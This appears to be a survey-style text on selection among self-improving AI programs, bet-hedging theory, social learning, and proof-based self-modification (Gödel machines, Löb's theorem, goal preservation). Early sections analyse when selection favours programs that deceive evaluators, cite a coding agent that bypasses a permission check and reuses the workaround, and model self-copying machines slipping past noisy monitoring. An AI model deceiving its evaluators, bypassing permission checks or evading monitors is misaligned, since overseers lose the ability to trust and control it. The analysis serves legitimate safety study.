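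The proof fails if fitness has no upper limit, because there is then no finite value to multiply by 0.9. Suppose each program in a main line leaves 10% locked copies, 1% successors that continue the line, and 89% successors with fitness zero. If fitness along the line rises fast enough, each new program's successors outnumber all earlier programs, including the locked copies. About 89% of the population then has fitness zero in every generation, even though average fitness grows without limit. Harris proves that average fitness must reach arbitrarily high values in the unbounded case, but does not know whether it can keep returning to low ones. Harris tentatively recommends that whoever allocates computing power cap the reward, which avoids the problem.

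### Selection for deceiving evaluators

A program's fitness may have little to do with its usefulness. Harris shows that under the locked-copy condition, expected usefulness converges to the level typical of the fittest programs, if expected usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness. That level need not be high. The result also does not cover cases where a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, because a program can be dangerous even if its share of the population is close to zero.

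In the paper's model of deception, a program's fitness is the sum of two scores, one for real capability and one for misleading its evaluators. Any level of one can occur with any level of the other, and deceptive programs are neither better nor worse than honest ones at designing capable successors. With locked copies and bounded fitness, both scores converge to their maximum. For example, if the capability score can reach 10 and the deception score can reach 5, the maximum fitness is 15, and only a program with the highest possible score on both can reach it.

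The additive scoring and the independence assumption determine which program scores highest, but the convergence theorem holds without them, so the highest-scoring program would still win under other assumptions. If each point gained by deception lowers capability by two points, the best program scores 10 and is completely honest. If it lowers capability by only half a point, the best program scores 12.5, with 5 points from deception and 7.5 from capability, and selection favours a deceptive program that is less capable than the best honest one. If evaluators catch deception often enough for it to lower scores on average, the best program is again honest. Whether selection favours deception therefore depends on how much it reduces capability and how often it succeeds, both of which are set by assumption in the model.

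Harris suggests replacing human judgement with automated tests. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators, though they could still exploit flaws in the tests. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, earns a high score for completing the task and stores the workaround as a skill for later use. A test that scores only task completion will keep favouring such updates, even if no one is deceived.

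An automated evaluator can also be biased from the start or become biased over time. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which language models acting as judges preferred answers in certain positions or styles. They warn that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, its blind spots may get worse with each round. Such drift would also undermine the convergence theorem, because a locked copy would not keep its fitness.

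Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out a good deal. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions, or respond to one another or to human behaviour, and they do not adapt their designs to the current population. They also do not merge code or borrow parts from other branches. The ban on borrowing may be the least realistic simplification, because a laboratory that finds a useful tool in one program can add it to all the others, and their lineages are then no longer separate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole AI research system instead of lineages. In this system, better AI makes further research more productive, and the system's behaviour depends on how much of each improvement feeds back into research, how long this takes, and how quickly further progress gets harder. Such a model can describe how fast capability grows, but not which kinds of program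 come to dominate.

### Machines in a competitive market

In Harris's model, the people who allocate computing power act as a single planner. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which competing firms allocate it, each trying to maximise its own profit.

Firms combine machines with electricity, which is in fixed supply, to produce output that can become either consumer goods or new machines. Each machine's software determines how its output is divided. A machine of type h first makes h new machines, if it has enough electricity, and turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. It copies its software onto each new machine. People cannot change the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine receives.

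Each generation of machines has to replace itself, so in equilibrium every machine makes exactly one new machine. Suppose that in the efficient equilibrium, where people get as many consumer goods as possible, each machine produces 3 units of output, of which one is a new machine and 2 are goods. A copying error creates a machine that makes 1.1 new machines and 1.9 units of goods. If it gets the same amount of electricity as the others, its line grows by 10% per generation and is more than a hundred times as large after fifty generations. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if no small group of altered machines can outgrow the rest.

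If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, the efficient equilibrium can be stable. Self-promoting machines, which make more than one copy of themselves, may then have a price of zero. A firm that owned one would lose money by letting it make too many copies, so it would give the machine less electricity. But even with this transparency, the efficient equilibrium can also occur with the same price for every type of machine. It is then unstable, because firms earn as much from extra machines as from consumer goods and have no reason to limit the self-promoting ones.

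If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. Any self-promoting machine can then invade the efficient equilibrium. In the one other equilibrium, the economy produces only machines and people get no consumer goods. There are so many machines that each has just enough electricity to replace itself. This equilibrium is stable because no machine could make more than one copy, even if it were programmed to.

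The main result concerns the cases in between, where buyers see a signal equal to the number of machines that a given machine made, plus random noise between −a and a. In the efficient equilibrium every machine makes one copy, so all signals lie between 1 − a and 1 + a. A machine that makes slightly more than one copy gives itself away only if the noise happens to be close to its upper limit. Even if firms scrap all the copies whenever this happens, the machine's line still grows per generation by a factor of

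h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the noise is no greater than x. Ely and Szentes show that this factor exceeds 1 when h is just above 1, however small a is. As the excess shrinks, the chance of detection falls faster than the reproductive advantage. The only stable equilibrium is again the one without consumer goods.

But more precise monitoring slows the invasion. Suppose the noise lies between −0.1 and 0.1, with values steadily less likely towards both ends. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5% per generation and doubles in about 140 generations. If the noise is ten times smaller, the most successful invader makes only 1.0001 copies, and its line takes about 14,000 generations to double. The paper compares equilibria and does not calculate how long the economy would take to get from one to the other.

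The result also depends on the shape of the noise. Ely and Szentes assume a continuous probability density, which has to fall to zero at both ends of the range. If every value between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would be detected 5% of the time. If firms then scrapped the copies, its line would shrink by about 4% per generation. So a detector with a sharp cut-off could protect the efficient equilibrium, even though a far more precise one whose error density falls gradually to zero could not.

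Buyers in the model see only the signal from the machine that made the one they are buying. If they could trace its ancestry, they could average the signals of many generations. With fading noise between −0.1 and 0.1, they could clearly detect an excess of 1% after about 67 generations. An excess a tenth as large would take a hundred times as long to detect but no more than ten times as long to spread, so a small enough excess would still spread before buyers detected it.

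This is a problem for Harris's suggestion of automated tests. The signal in the market model is an automated measurement without human judgement, and none of the machines deceives anyone. Self-promotion spreads anyway, because the measurement is slightly inexact and the machines control part of what determines their fitness.

### Programs that learn from their ancestors

The machines in the market model only copy themselves, and Harris takes the design probabilities in his model as given. In *Recursion and Evolution*, Arvanitakis (2020) asks how a program could use its own ancestry to work out what to write next.

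The program can edit its own code and keeps a record of its ancestors' code. Every ancestor survived long enough to leave a successor, so any regularity in the record may reflect something the environment requires. The program searches for the simplest rule that turns each ancestor into the next, then applies that rule to its own code to produce its successors. Arvanitakis calls this procedure "diagonalization".

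Suppose the environment eliminates every program that fails to output the next whole number. The first few programs try many outputs, and by luck one line survives with 1, 2 and 3. The simplest rule that fits these outputs is "add 1", so the third program gives its successors the output 4, and they survive without luck.

The program stores the rule in its own code, so it can apply the same procedure to the rule. If the environment requires the series 1, 2, 3 and so on, then 1, 3, 5, and then 1, 4, 7, the successful rules are "add 1", "add 2" and "add 3". The program can then predict that "add 4" will work for the fourth series before that series starts. Arvanitakis points out that a fixed procedure outside the program could not do this, because the rules would not be part of the code it examines.

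The procedure can also preserve parts of the code, most simply by copying any part that is identical in all the ancestors. As Arvanitakis notes, this makes sense only if earlier programs changed the part and the changed versions died out. A part that no program ever changed would also be identical in all the ancestors, even if it was useless.

In the second part of the work, Arvanitakis adds rewards and punishments, so that a program can learn from a mistake without dying. A punished program can simply undo its most recent change, which is often right, although an earlier change may be at fault. It can also leave punished ancestors out of the record when it looks for a rule. Or it can search for a test that identifies the changes its ancestors rejected, and use that test to screen new ones. A lineage that always follows the reward can get stuck at a design that is better than similar designs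 but not the best possible. Arvanitakis suggests that programs could learn to behave more randomly when they have rewards to spare.

These are thought experiments, with no population model or measured growth rates. They are compatible with Harris's tree, where a program's code can include a record of its ancestors, and they show how selection itself could make variation directed. Their weak point is inferring the rule from the record, because more than one rule can fit. The survivors 1, 2 and 4 fit both "double it", which predicts 8 next, and "add one more each time", which predicts 7. Arvanitakis recommends using the inferred rule for most successors but not all, so that the lineage might survive if the rule is wrong.

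## When relying on inherited information pays

The number of successors that should follow an inherited rule depends on how reliable the rule is. An agent may also be able to check the environment before it decides. Weighing these choices requires knowing how a lineage's good and bad generations combine.

### Long-run growth

They multiply, which is why Harris's lineage exponent is a geometric mean. Its logarithm, Λ, is an ordinary average and easier to work with. If a lineage grows by a factor W_t in generation t, then over T generations

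Λ = (ln W_1 + ln W_2 + … + ln W_T) / T

As long as the environment's statistics stay the same, this average settles at the mean of ln W. In *A model for the generation and transmission of variations in evolution*, Rivoire and Leibler (2014) use Λ to compare systems of inheritance, because a population with a higher Λ almost surely displaces one with a lower Λ.

A design's average fitness can be very different from the growth rate of a typical lineage. A design that has fitness 2 in half of all generations and 0.5 in the other half has an average fitness of 1.25, so the expected size of its lineage after 100 generations is about five billion times the starting size. But a typical lineage doubles fifty times and halves fifty times, so it ends at its starting size. The expected size is so large because a few extremely lucky lineages grow enormously.

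The ecologist Dan Cohen applied this reasoning to the seeds of annual plants in 1966. Suppose that six years in ten are wet. A seed that germinates produces ten new seeds in a wet year and none in a dry year, while a dormant seed survives either way. If every seed germinates, the average yield is six seeds per seed per year, but the lineage dies out in the first dry year. If 56% of the seeds germinate each year, the average falls to 3.8, but the lineage more than doubles per year in the long run, and no other percentage does better. *Bet-hedging* means spreading a lineage over several designs in this way, so that no single state of the environment ruins it. *Natural sequence variants of yeast environmental sensors confer cell-to-cell expression variability* notes that biologists define it as a gain in the geometric mean of fitness at the expense of the arithmetic mean. *Bet-hedging and variability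 in plant development* gives semi-arid climates as a case where theory predicts it, because rain today is a poor predictor of how much water there will be later.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, had solved the equivalent problem for gambling in 1956. His gambler receives tips over a noisy wire and reinvests all winnings. Betting everything on the horse most likely to win maximises expected wealth but eventually bankrupts the gambler. To maximise long-run growth, the gambler should divide the money among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning, which is known as the Kelly rule, or proportional betting. The best strategy for Cohen's seeds comes close to this rule when wet years are very productive. With a yield of a hundred seeds instead of ten, the best share to germinate is 59.6%, almost exactly the chance of a wet year.

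### When to copy, hedge or look

In a hypothetical environment with two states, a design that matches the current state has fitness 2 and a mismatched design has fitness 0.5. The state stays the same from one generation to the next with probability p. The agents know which design worked in the last generation. They can also observe a *cue*, a sign of the current state that is right 80% of the time. Every agent in the lineage sees the same cue.

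If all successors copy the design that last worked, they match with probability p, and log growth is

Λ = p ln 2 + (1 − p) ln 0.5 = (2p − 1) ln 2

Following the cue gives 0.6 × ln 2 = 0.416 for any p. Copying gives 0.555 at p = 0.9, so it is better there, but at p = 0.6 it gives only 0.139.

The lineage can improve on this by hedging. If a share q of successors has the old design and the rest have the other one, the lineage grows by a factor of 0.5 + 1.5q when the state stays the same and 2 − 1.5q when it changes. At p = 0.6, the best value of q is two thirds. The growth factors are then 1.5 and 1, and log growth is 0.6 × ln 1.5 = 0.243. This is much better than copying but well below the 0.416 from the cue.

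| Chance that the state stays the same (p) | Copy the old design | Best share on the old design | Growth with that share | Follow the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.223 | 0.416 |
| 0.6 | 0.139 | 67% | 0.243 | 0.416 |
| 0.7 | 0.277 | 83% | 0.305 | 0.416 |
| 0.8 | 0.416 | 100% | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| 0.9 | 0.555 | 100% | 0.555 | 0.416 |

So an agent that has to choose between the past and the cue should use whichever is right more often, and it should hedge if even the better one is not reliable enough. How reliable is enough depends on the cost of a mistake. If a matching design has fitness a and a mismatched one has fitness b, the best share to put on the likelier design is

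q = [p(a + b) − b] / (a − b)

where p is the chance that this design is right. Hedging stops being worthwhile when p reaches a/(a + b), which is 0.8 in the example. If mismatched agents die (b = 0), the formula reduces to q = p, which is the Kelly rule, and hedging always pays. The best modification rate for an environment that changes every T generations, 1/T, follows the same rule. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens later tested the choice between past and present information in fruit flies.

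At p = 0.6, a hedging lineage outgrows a copying lineage in the long run, although it grows more slowly in most generations. In six generations out of ten, the copying lineage doubles while the hedging lineage grows by half. After ten generations, the copying lineage is still ahead about one time in six, and a small population might have lost its hedgers by then. After fifty generations, the hedging lineage is typically about 190 times as large as the copying lineage.

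A lineage can also limit its losses by using a single compromise design. A design with fitness 1.3 in both states would grow at 0.262, slightly faster than the hedging lineage at p = 0.6. *Geometry of environment-to-phenotype mapping* (2018) derives compromise, hedging and cue-following from one optimisation problem. When the cue is too noisy to be useful, the best population has either one compromise design or a mix of specialists in proportion to how often each environment occurs.

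An agent can also combine the cue with what it has inherited. At p = 0.9, the old design is still right 69% of the time when the cue contradicts the past, so the agent does best by giving 82% of its successors the old design and the rest the other. When the cue agrees with the past, it does best by giving all of them the old design. Using the cue this way raises log growth only from 0.555 to 0.563, so it is not worth giving up even 1% of successors to obtain it. At p = 0.6, where the inherited design is a poor predictor of the right one, giving up as much as 15% of successors for the cue would be better than hedging without it.

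The cue would help more if each agent had its own, with independent errors. About 80% of a large lineage would then match in every generation, so the lineage would grow steadily by a factor of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7, or 0.531 in logarithms, although no agent is better informed than before. Copying would do better than such a cue only if p were above about 0.88. Donaldson-Matasci (2013), in *When unreliable cues are good enough*, points out that earlier theory almost completely overlooked the difference between shared and individual cues. Individual cues have the same advantage as hedging, which Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, describes as reducing the correlation between members of a genotype. Successors that run on the same language model would probably misread a cue in the same way, so they would gain little from looking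 separately.

Independent errors average out only if there are enough agents. In the 1970s John Gillespie showed how selection penalises variation in offspring numbers. Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, restates the principle that when the variation lies mainly within generations, the penalty is inversely proportional to population size. Selection would therefore penalise independent errors more heavily in an archive of eighty agents than in a population of thousands.

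### How a population stores a record

The example assumed that agents know which design last worked. A population can carry this information even if no agent has it. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of designs A and B. One generation in state A multiplies the number of A agents by 2 and the number of B agents by 0.5, so the population becomes 80% A. A second generation in state A raises this to 94%, while a generation in state B instead would return it to 50%. The shares therefore record how many more generations the population has spent in one state than in the other.

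A statistician would get the same numbers from Bayes' rule. Let one hypothesis be that A occurs 80% of the time, and the other that B does. Someone who starts out undecided and observes A should give the first hypothesis a probability of 80%. After a second A this rises to 94%, and after an A and a B it is back at 50%. The two calculations agree because the formulas have the same form:

x′_i = x_i f_i / f̄

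P(H_i | E) = P(H_i) P(E | H_i) / P(E)

The upper formula is the *replicator equation*, which describes selection without mutation. The share of type i in the next generation, x′_i, is its current share times its fitness f_i, divided by average fitness f̄. Bayes' rule has the same form. The new probability of hypothesis H_i is its old probability times the probability of the evidence E if H_i is true, divided by the overall probability of E. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, found this match independently.

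Harper treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation, because a type's fitness may depend on the rest of the population, whereas the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence does not depend on how many people believe other hypotheses. If an agent does well by exploiting a common design, its success partly reflects that design's popularity, so the population's shares no longer reflect only the external environment. Shalizi likewise claims only that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) stresses that the reverse does not hold, since many systems that grow proportionally follow the equation without inferring anything.

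The match also requires that designs never change. After ten generations in state A, design A outnumbers design B by about a million to one, and the population needs ten generations in state B to return to equal numbers. Selection without variation gives old evidence the same weight as new evidence, which is right only if the right answer never changes. If 10% of successors switch designs in each generation, A's share never rises above about 87%, and B regains the majority after two generations in state B. Akyıldız (2017) showed in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* that the equation with mutation corresponds to prediction in a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of something that changes unobserved, with mutation probabilities in place of beliefs about how the hidden state changes. A lineage that switches too rarely therefore corresponds to an observer who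 underestimates how fast the world changes.

Finite populations lose parts of the record entirely. In an archive of eighty agents that began with equal numbers of A and B, the expected number with design B is below one after four generations in state A. Selection cannot bring back a missing design, just as Bayes' rule cannot raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. Keeping earlier agents in an archive, or old examples in a training set, guards against this loss.

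### Inherited against present information

Many designs vary continuously rather than between two options. In the model by Rivoire and Leibler, the best value of a trait drifts around a long-term average, and each agent inherits a value from its parent. When only agents with exactly the right value survive, the survivors' trait shows what the optimum was. The best value for a successor is then a weighted average of a prediction from the old optimum and the current cue:

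successor's value = (V_cue × a × old optimum + V_env × cue) / (V_cue + V_env)

The noisier the cue, the more weight inherited information should get. Let V_cue be the variance of the cue's errors, V_env the variance of the environment's unpredictable changes, and a the correlation between one generation's optimum and the next. Suppose a is 0.9, the old optimum is 10 and the cue is 13, all measured from the long-term average. The prediction from inheritance alone is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If V_cue is three times V_env, this prediction gets three quarters of the weight, and the combined estimate is 10. If V_cue is a third of V_env, the prediction gets one quarter of the weight, and the estimate is 12. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to guide aircraft, uses the same weights.

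The weighted average is only a best guess, so successors should vary around it by as much as the remaining uncertainty. With V_env = 1 and V_cue = 3, the best variance is 0.75. Rivoire and Leibler show that without a cue, any difference between the lineage's spread and the environment's unpredictability lowers growth. For example, suppose there are two states, p is 0.9, mismatched agents die and matching agents have fitness 2. A lineage that puts 90% of successors on the old design grows at 0.368, while one that puts only 60% on it, as if the environment were much less stable, grows at 0.142.

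The model can also be used to work out whether agents should pass on random variation when their designs tolerate some mismatch. The result depends on the correlation a and on the variance of the optimum, measured in units of the squared width of the bell curve that describes tolerance. At a correlation of 0.2, random variation does not help if the optimum's variance is below 1. Above 1, agents should vary at random but not transmit their deviations, because a deviation that worked for the parent is a poor predictor of what the successor needs. At a correlation of 0.9, transmitted variation helps once the optimum's variance reaches about 0.1, and adding variation that is not transmitted helps only above about 90. Variation therefore helps only when the optimum fluctuates enough, and this threshold is lower in more predictable environments.

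Information from the environment follows a similar pattern. Rivoire and Leibler compared agents that use a cue only for themselves with agents that write it into what their offspring inherit, as Lamarck supposed organisms do. Passing the cue on works better when successive environments are strongly correlated. But the model leaves out the costs of sensing, error correction and storage, and they present its results as theoretical limits. The model also assumes reliable inheritance, which a lineage needs before it can benefit from passing on its experience.

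In 2011 the biologists John McNamara and Sasha Dall described another reason to ignore a fairly good cue, which they called the "multiplier effect". Suppose there are two sites whose environments never change, one suited to design A and the other to design B, with the same fitnesses of 2 and 0.5 as before. A lineage begins with one agent at each site, and successors stay where their parent lived. If every agent has design A, the agent at the site suited to A has 32 descendants after five generations and the other has almost none. Almost every agent is then at a site that suits it, although none has used a cue. A lineage whose agents follow individual cues, each right 80% of the time, grows by a factor of 1.7 per generation at both sites. It is larger for the first four generations, but after ten it has about 400 agents, while the lineage that ignores cues has 1,024. The effect weakens if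 the sites change often or successors move between them at random.

In later work with Olof Leimar, McNamara and Dall treated genes as cues. Selection makes genes correlate with the environments in which they did well, so a developing organism can use its own genes as evidence of which environment it is likely to be in. They distinguish these selection-based cues from detection-based ones, which an individual or its mother observes directly. *Genes as Cues of Relatedness and Social Evolution in Heterogeneous Environments* notes that organisms could combine genetic, environmental and transgenerational cues in one strategy.

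It is less clear how often organisms rely on parental information. *The Information Value of Non-Genetic Inheritance in Plants and Animals* reports simulations of seed germination and of locusts, which develop into different forms. In both, the environment's direct influence usually outweighed parental information unless offspring were especially bad at reading cues. According to *Adaptation to Temporally Fluctuating Environments by the Evolution of Maternal Effects* (2016), mothers should in theory prepare offspring for predictable changes and produce varied offspring when changes are unpredictable, but evidence that maternal effects are adaptive is mixed. They can evolve as a by-product of selection on the mothers. Programs may differ from seeds and locusts because they can easily inherit a detailed log.

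### Learning how much to hedge

All these strategies depend on statistics such as p, which a lineage would have to learn over many generations. In *Evolutionary learning of adaptation to varying environments through a transgenerational feedback*, Xue and Leibler (2016) propose a way to learn them without observing the environment. Each agent carries probabilities for the designs its offspring might have. Whenever an agent reproduces, it passes these probabilities on after slightly raising the one for its own design.

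This seems circular, because an agent would reinforce whatever it happened to be. It works because only agents that reproduce pass anything on, so designs that do well are over-represented among ancestors. Nakashima and Kobayashi (2021), in *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, extended the rule to longer records. Every few generations, an agent compares its probabilities with how often its ancestors had each design, and updates them:

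new probabilities = (1 − α) × old probabilities + α × ancestors' frequencies

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. In a constant environment, an agent that starts with equal probabilities will typically find that 80% of its ancestors had the better design, if the record is long and the fitnesses are again 2 and 0.5. With α = 1, its descendants will then have that design 80% of the time, and after the next update 94% of the time. These are the numbers from the Bayesian example, but now each agent carries the distribution that previously existed only in the population.

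When the environment varies, the rule leads to the best hedge. Suppose state A occurs at random in 60% of generations and two thirds of offspring have design A. The lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 in state A and 1 in state B. An agent with design A leaves 2/1.5 = 1.33 times as many offspring as the average agent in state A, and half as many in state B. Since 0.6 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, agents with design A are neither over- nor under-represented among ancestors in the long run, and the probabilities stop changing. If fewer than two thirds of offspring had design A, agents with that design would do better than average and the rule would increase their share.

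In simulations by Nakashima and Kobayashi, lineages that learned from their ancestors reached the best strategy faster, without communicating, than lineages that relied on random changes. The gain is larger when ancestors differ more in fitness. The theory assumes that the environment's states are independent across generations and that their probabilities never change.

A lineage can also learn too fast. With a high α and a short record, it would treat the last few generations as typical and stop hedging after a few lucky ones. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in populations evolving in several alternating environments. Populations that adapted quickly to each new environment had lower long-term fitness across all of them, while those that changed only a little each time evolved the ability to respond to the environment as needed, even when this ability reduced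 fitness in the short term.

### Copying from others

An agent can inherit tested designs from its ancestors or copy them from its contemporaries. Copying contemporaries takes less effort than working everything out independently, but the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that it need not benefit the population.

To illustrate his argument with numbers, suppose every agent has a fitness of 1, plus another 1 if it has the right behaviour. Learning the right behaviour individually lowers fitness by 0.3, so an individual learner has a fitness of 1.7. Copying doesn't lower fitness, but in each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and makes all old behaviour useless. The first copier in a population of individual learners has an average fitness of 1.9, so copying spreads. As it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be several changes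 out of date. When copiers make up about 74% of the population, they have the right behaviour only 70% of the time, so their average fitness is also 1.7. Selection then stops favouring copying, and the population's average fitness is the same as it was before copying existed.

Biologists came to see copiers as "scroungers" who live off information that others work to gather. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* explains that economists have found the same free-rider problem. When anyone can see the results of an experiment, each agent has a reason to leave experimenting to others, and the group explores too little. Some laboratory studies have found that people do explore less in this situation, but the evidence is mixed.

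Rogers's result depends on the assumption that agents either copy or learn, and that copiers cannot tell when they have copied something useless. In 2007, Magnus Enquist and his colleagues proposed a strategy of copying first and learning individually only if the copied behaviour fails. If everyone in the example did this and could recognise failure, only a tenth of them would need to learn individually in an average generation, and average earnings would rise to 1.97. A program that tests an inherited tool before deciding whether to rewrite it follows the same strategy, and gains from it only if the test detects failure.

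Luke Rendell, Kevin Laland and their colleagues offered a €10,000 prize for the best strategy in a computer tournament and published the results in 2010. Simulated agents had 100 possible acts, whose payoffs differed widely and changed over time. In each round, an agent could *innovate*, which revealed the payoff of a new act, *observe*, which showed what others were doing and gave an inaccurate estimate of the payoff, or *exploit*, which meant performing an act it already knew. Only exploiting earned anything. Agents died at random, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring, which usually inherited their strategy. The 104 entries first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed in a larger contest.

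The winning strategy, *discountmachine*, which Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap submitted, learned almost entirely by observing, although many theorists had expected a mixture of copying and independent learning to win. Observing took up a round, just as innovating did, and was less accurate. It was still worthwhile because agents usually performed the best act they knew, so an observer tended to learn an act that another agent had already selected from several, rather than the random act that innovating produced.

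*Discountmachine* also gave old information less weight, using its estimate of how fast payoffs were changing. For example, if an act paid 20 when last seen, the average act pays 5, and each payoff has a 5% chance of changing per round, then after ten rounds there is a 60% chance that the act still pays 20. Its expected payoff is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14, so an act that paid 15 in the previous round would now be the better choice. In the earlier example with p = 0.9, the design that last worked is right 90% of the time, one that worked two generations ago 82%, and one that worked three generations ago less than 76%, which is less reliable than the 80% cue.

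A strategy can win the tournament by outcompeting others without making the population better off, so the result does not refute Rogers. The result also depends on agents revealing their best acts. If they displayed every act they tried, observers would no longer benefit from others' selection but would still make errors in observing.

People sometimes copy less than would be best in such models. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several research groups found that people copied too little in laboratory experiments. Programmers in online contests behaved more like *discountmachine*, according to *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*. All entries were public, and only 3.8% of them had new code in at least half their lines. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, half of all entries scored above 0.9 when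 compared with the leading entry at the time. Only 26% were that similar to entries submitted after the leading one, so the programmers were mostly copying the best available code and not simply the latest.

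## What an agent can and cannot guarantee by reasoning about its own changes

Copying a design that worked relies on past cases, and testing a new one relies on a sample of tasks. A software agent can also read its own code and try to work out what a new version would do before making the change. How much error this removes depends on what the agent can prove about itself, how well it chooses, and which changes it thinks of.

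### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) explains how the Gödel machine finds the proof it needs before each rewrite. The machine starts with two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the computer's hardware, the machine's own program, the environment and the utility function. The utility function is typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

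The searcher runs programs that generate proofs, giving longer programs less time. It looks for a proof that running a particular replacement program now would give higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher. The replacement may even overwrite the utility function, but only if doing so gives higher expected utility under the old one.

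Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite would earn more expected reward than keeping the current code and continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would raise expected reward from 100 to 105, but the machine could expect 120 by waiting for a better one. The required theorem is then false, so a machine with correct axioms cannot prove it and will keep searching. For this reason Schmidhuber calls the accepted changes "globally optimal", relative to the axioms and the original search method.

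Some useful changes cannot be proved useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes itself only when it can prove the change is useful, therefore has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Rice's theorem also implies that no general procedure can tell which programs have a given nontrivial behaviour. Schmidhuber considers this limit less important, because it concerns infinite classes of functions and a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

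Limited time and knowledge are bigger obstacles in practice. The machine has to find the proof with the computing power it has, and its axioms must contain enough about the world to settle the question. This is feasible for some changes. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the new version, whatever the exact utilities are. Schmidhuber also describes a hungry agent at 8 p.m. that may be able to prove it should leave for the shops now, before planning a route, because they close at 8:30. But no one has axioms that would settle whether a new prompt will help a language model repair software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests.

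A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its axioms are true. Physical hardware sometimes fails, so Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine would prove only that a change is beneficial with a certain probability.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Proofs become harder when the successor will itself act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013. Their agent takes an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the point of a more capable successor is that it will find actions its parent did not think of. The agent therefore needs a general argument:

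1. The successor will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent has to prove the second step inside T, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits when it can do so. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S", then T can already prove S. For example, if T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. When S is "this action is safe", T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only if it can prove S directly. The agent therefore has no general reason to trust the successor's proofs and has to go back to checking each action.

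The agent could trust a successor that uses a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But suppose the first agent has 100 extra axioms, each of which lets it prove that the system without that axiom is reliable. Its successor can have 99 of them, the next one 98, and after 100 generations none are left. The lineage loses reasoning power in every generation even if no agent makes a mistake.

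Schmidhuber writes that a proof of the Gödel machine's target theorem automatically covers all later changes that follow from the present one. That is true of any such proof the machine finds, but Löb's theorem limits which of these proofs exist.

LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation it would be in.

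In one version of the theory, an agent chooses a complete policy, with an action for every possible situation, in a single step. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment rewards only outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equivalent that behaves identically without it and earns just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has settled all its actions in advance never needs to trust a later version of itself.

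The other version chooses one action at a time, and here trust can fail. In an example from the paper, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance it chooses red the other time, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It may therefore press red twice, and would gain by turning itself into an agent that presses green. The theorem for this version rules out such cases by assumption. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. They also try weaker assumptions, but present all their results as preliminary.

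### Why an ideal agent keeps its goals

Whether an agent will preserve its goals is a separate question from whether it can prove its successor safe. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent will preserve its goals. An agent that wants to win at chess will expect to win more games if its future versions also want to win, so it has a reason to keep this goal. Bill Hibbard published a formal version of the argument in 2012 and presented it again in 2014 as Proposition 8.1 of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

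*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) finds that the argument depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In the paper's model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can choose any modification at any time and knows exactly what it is choosing.

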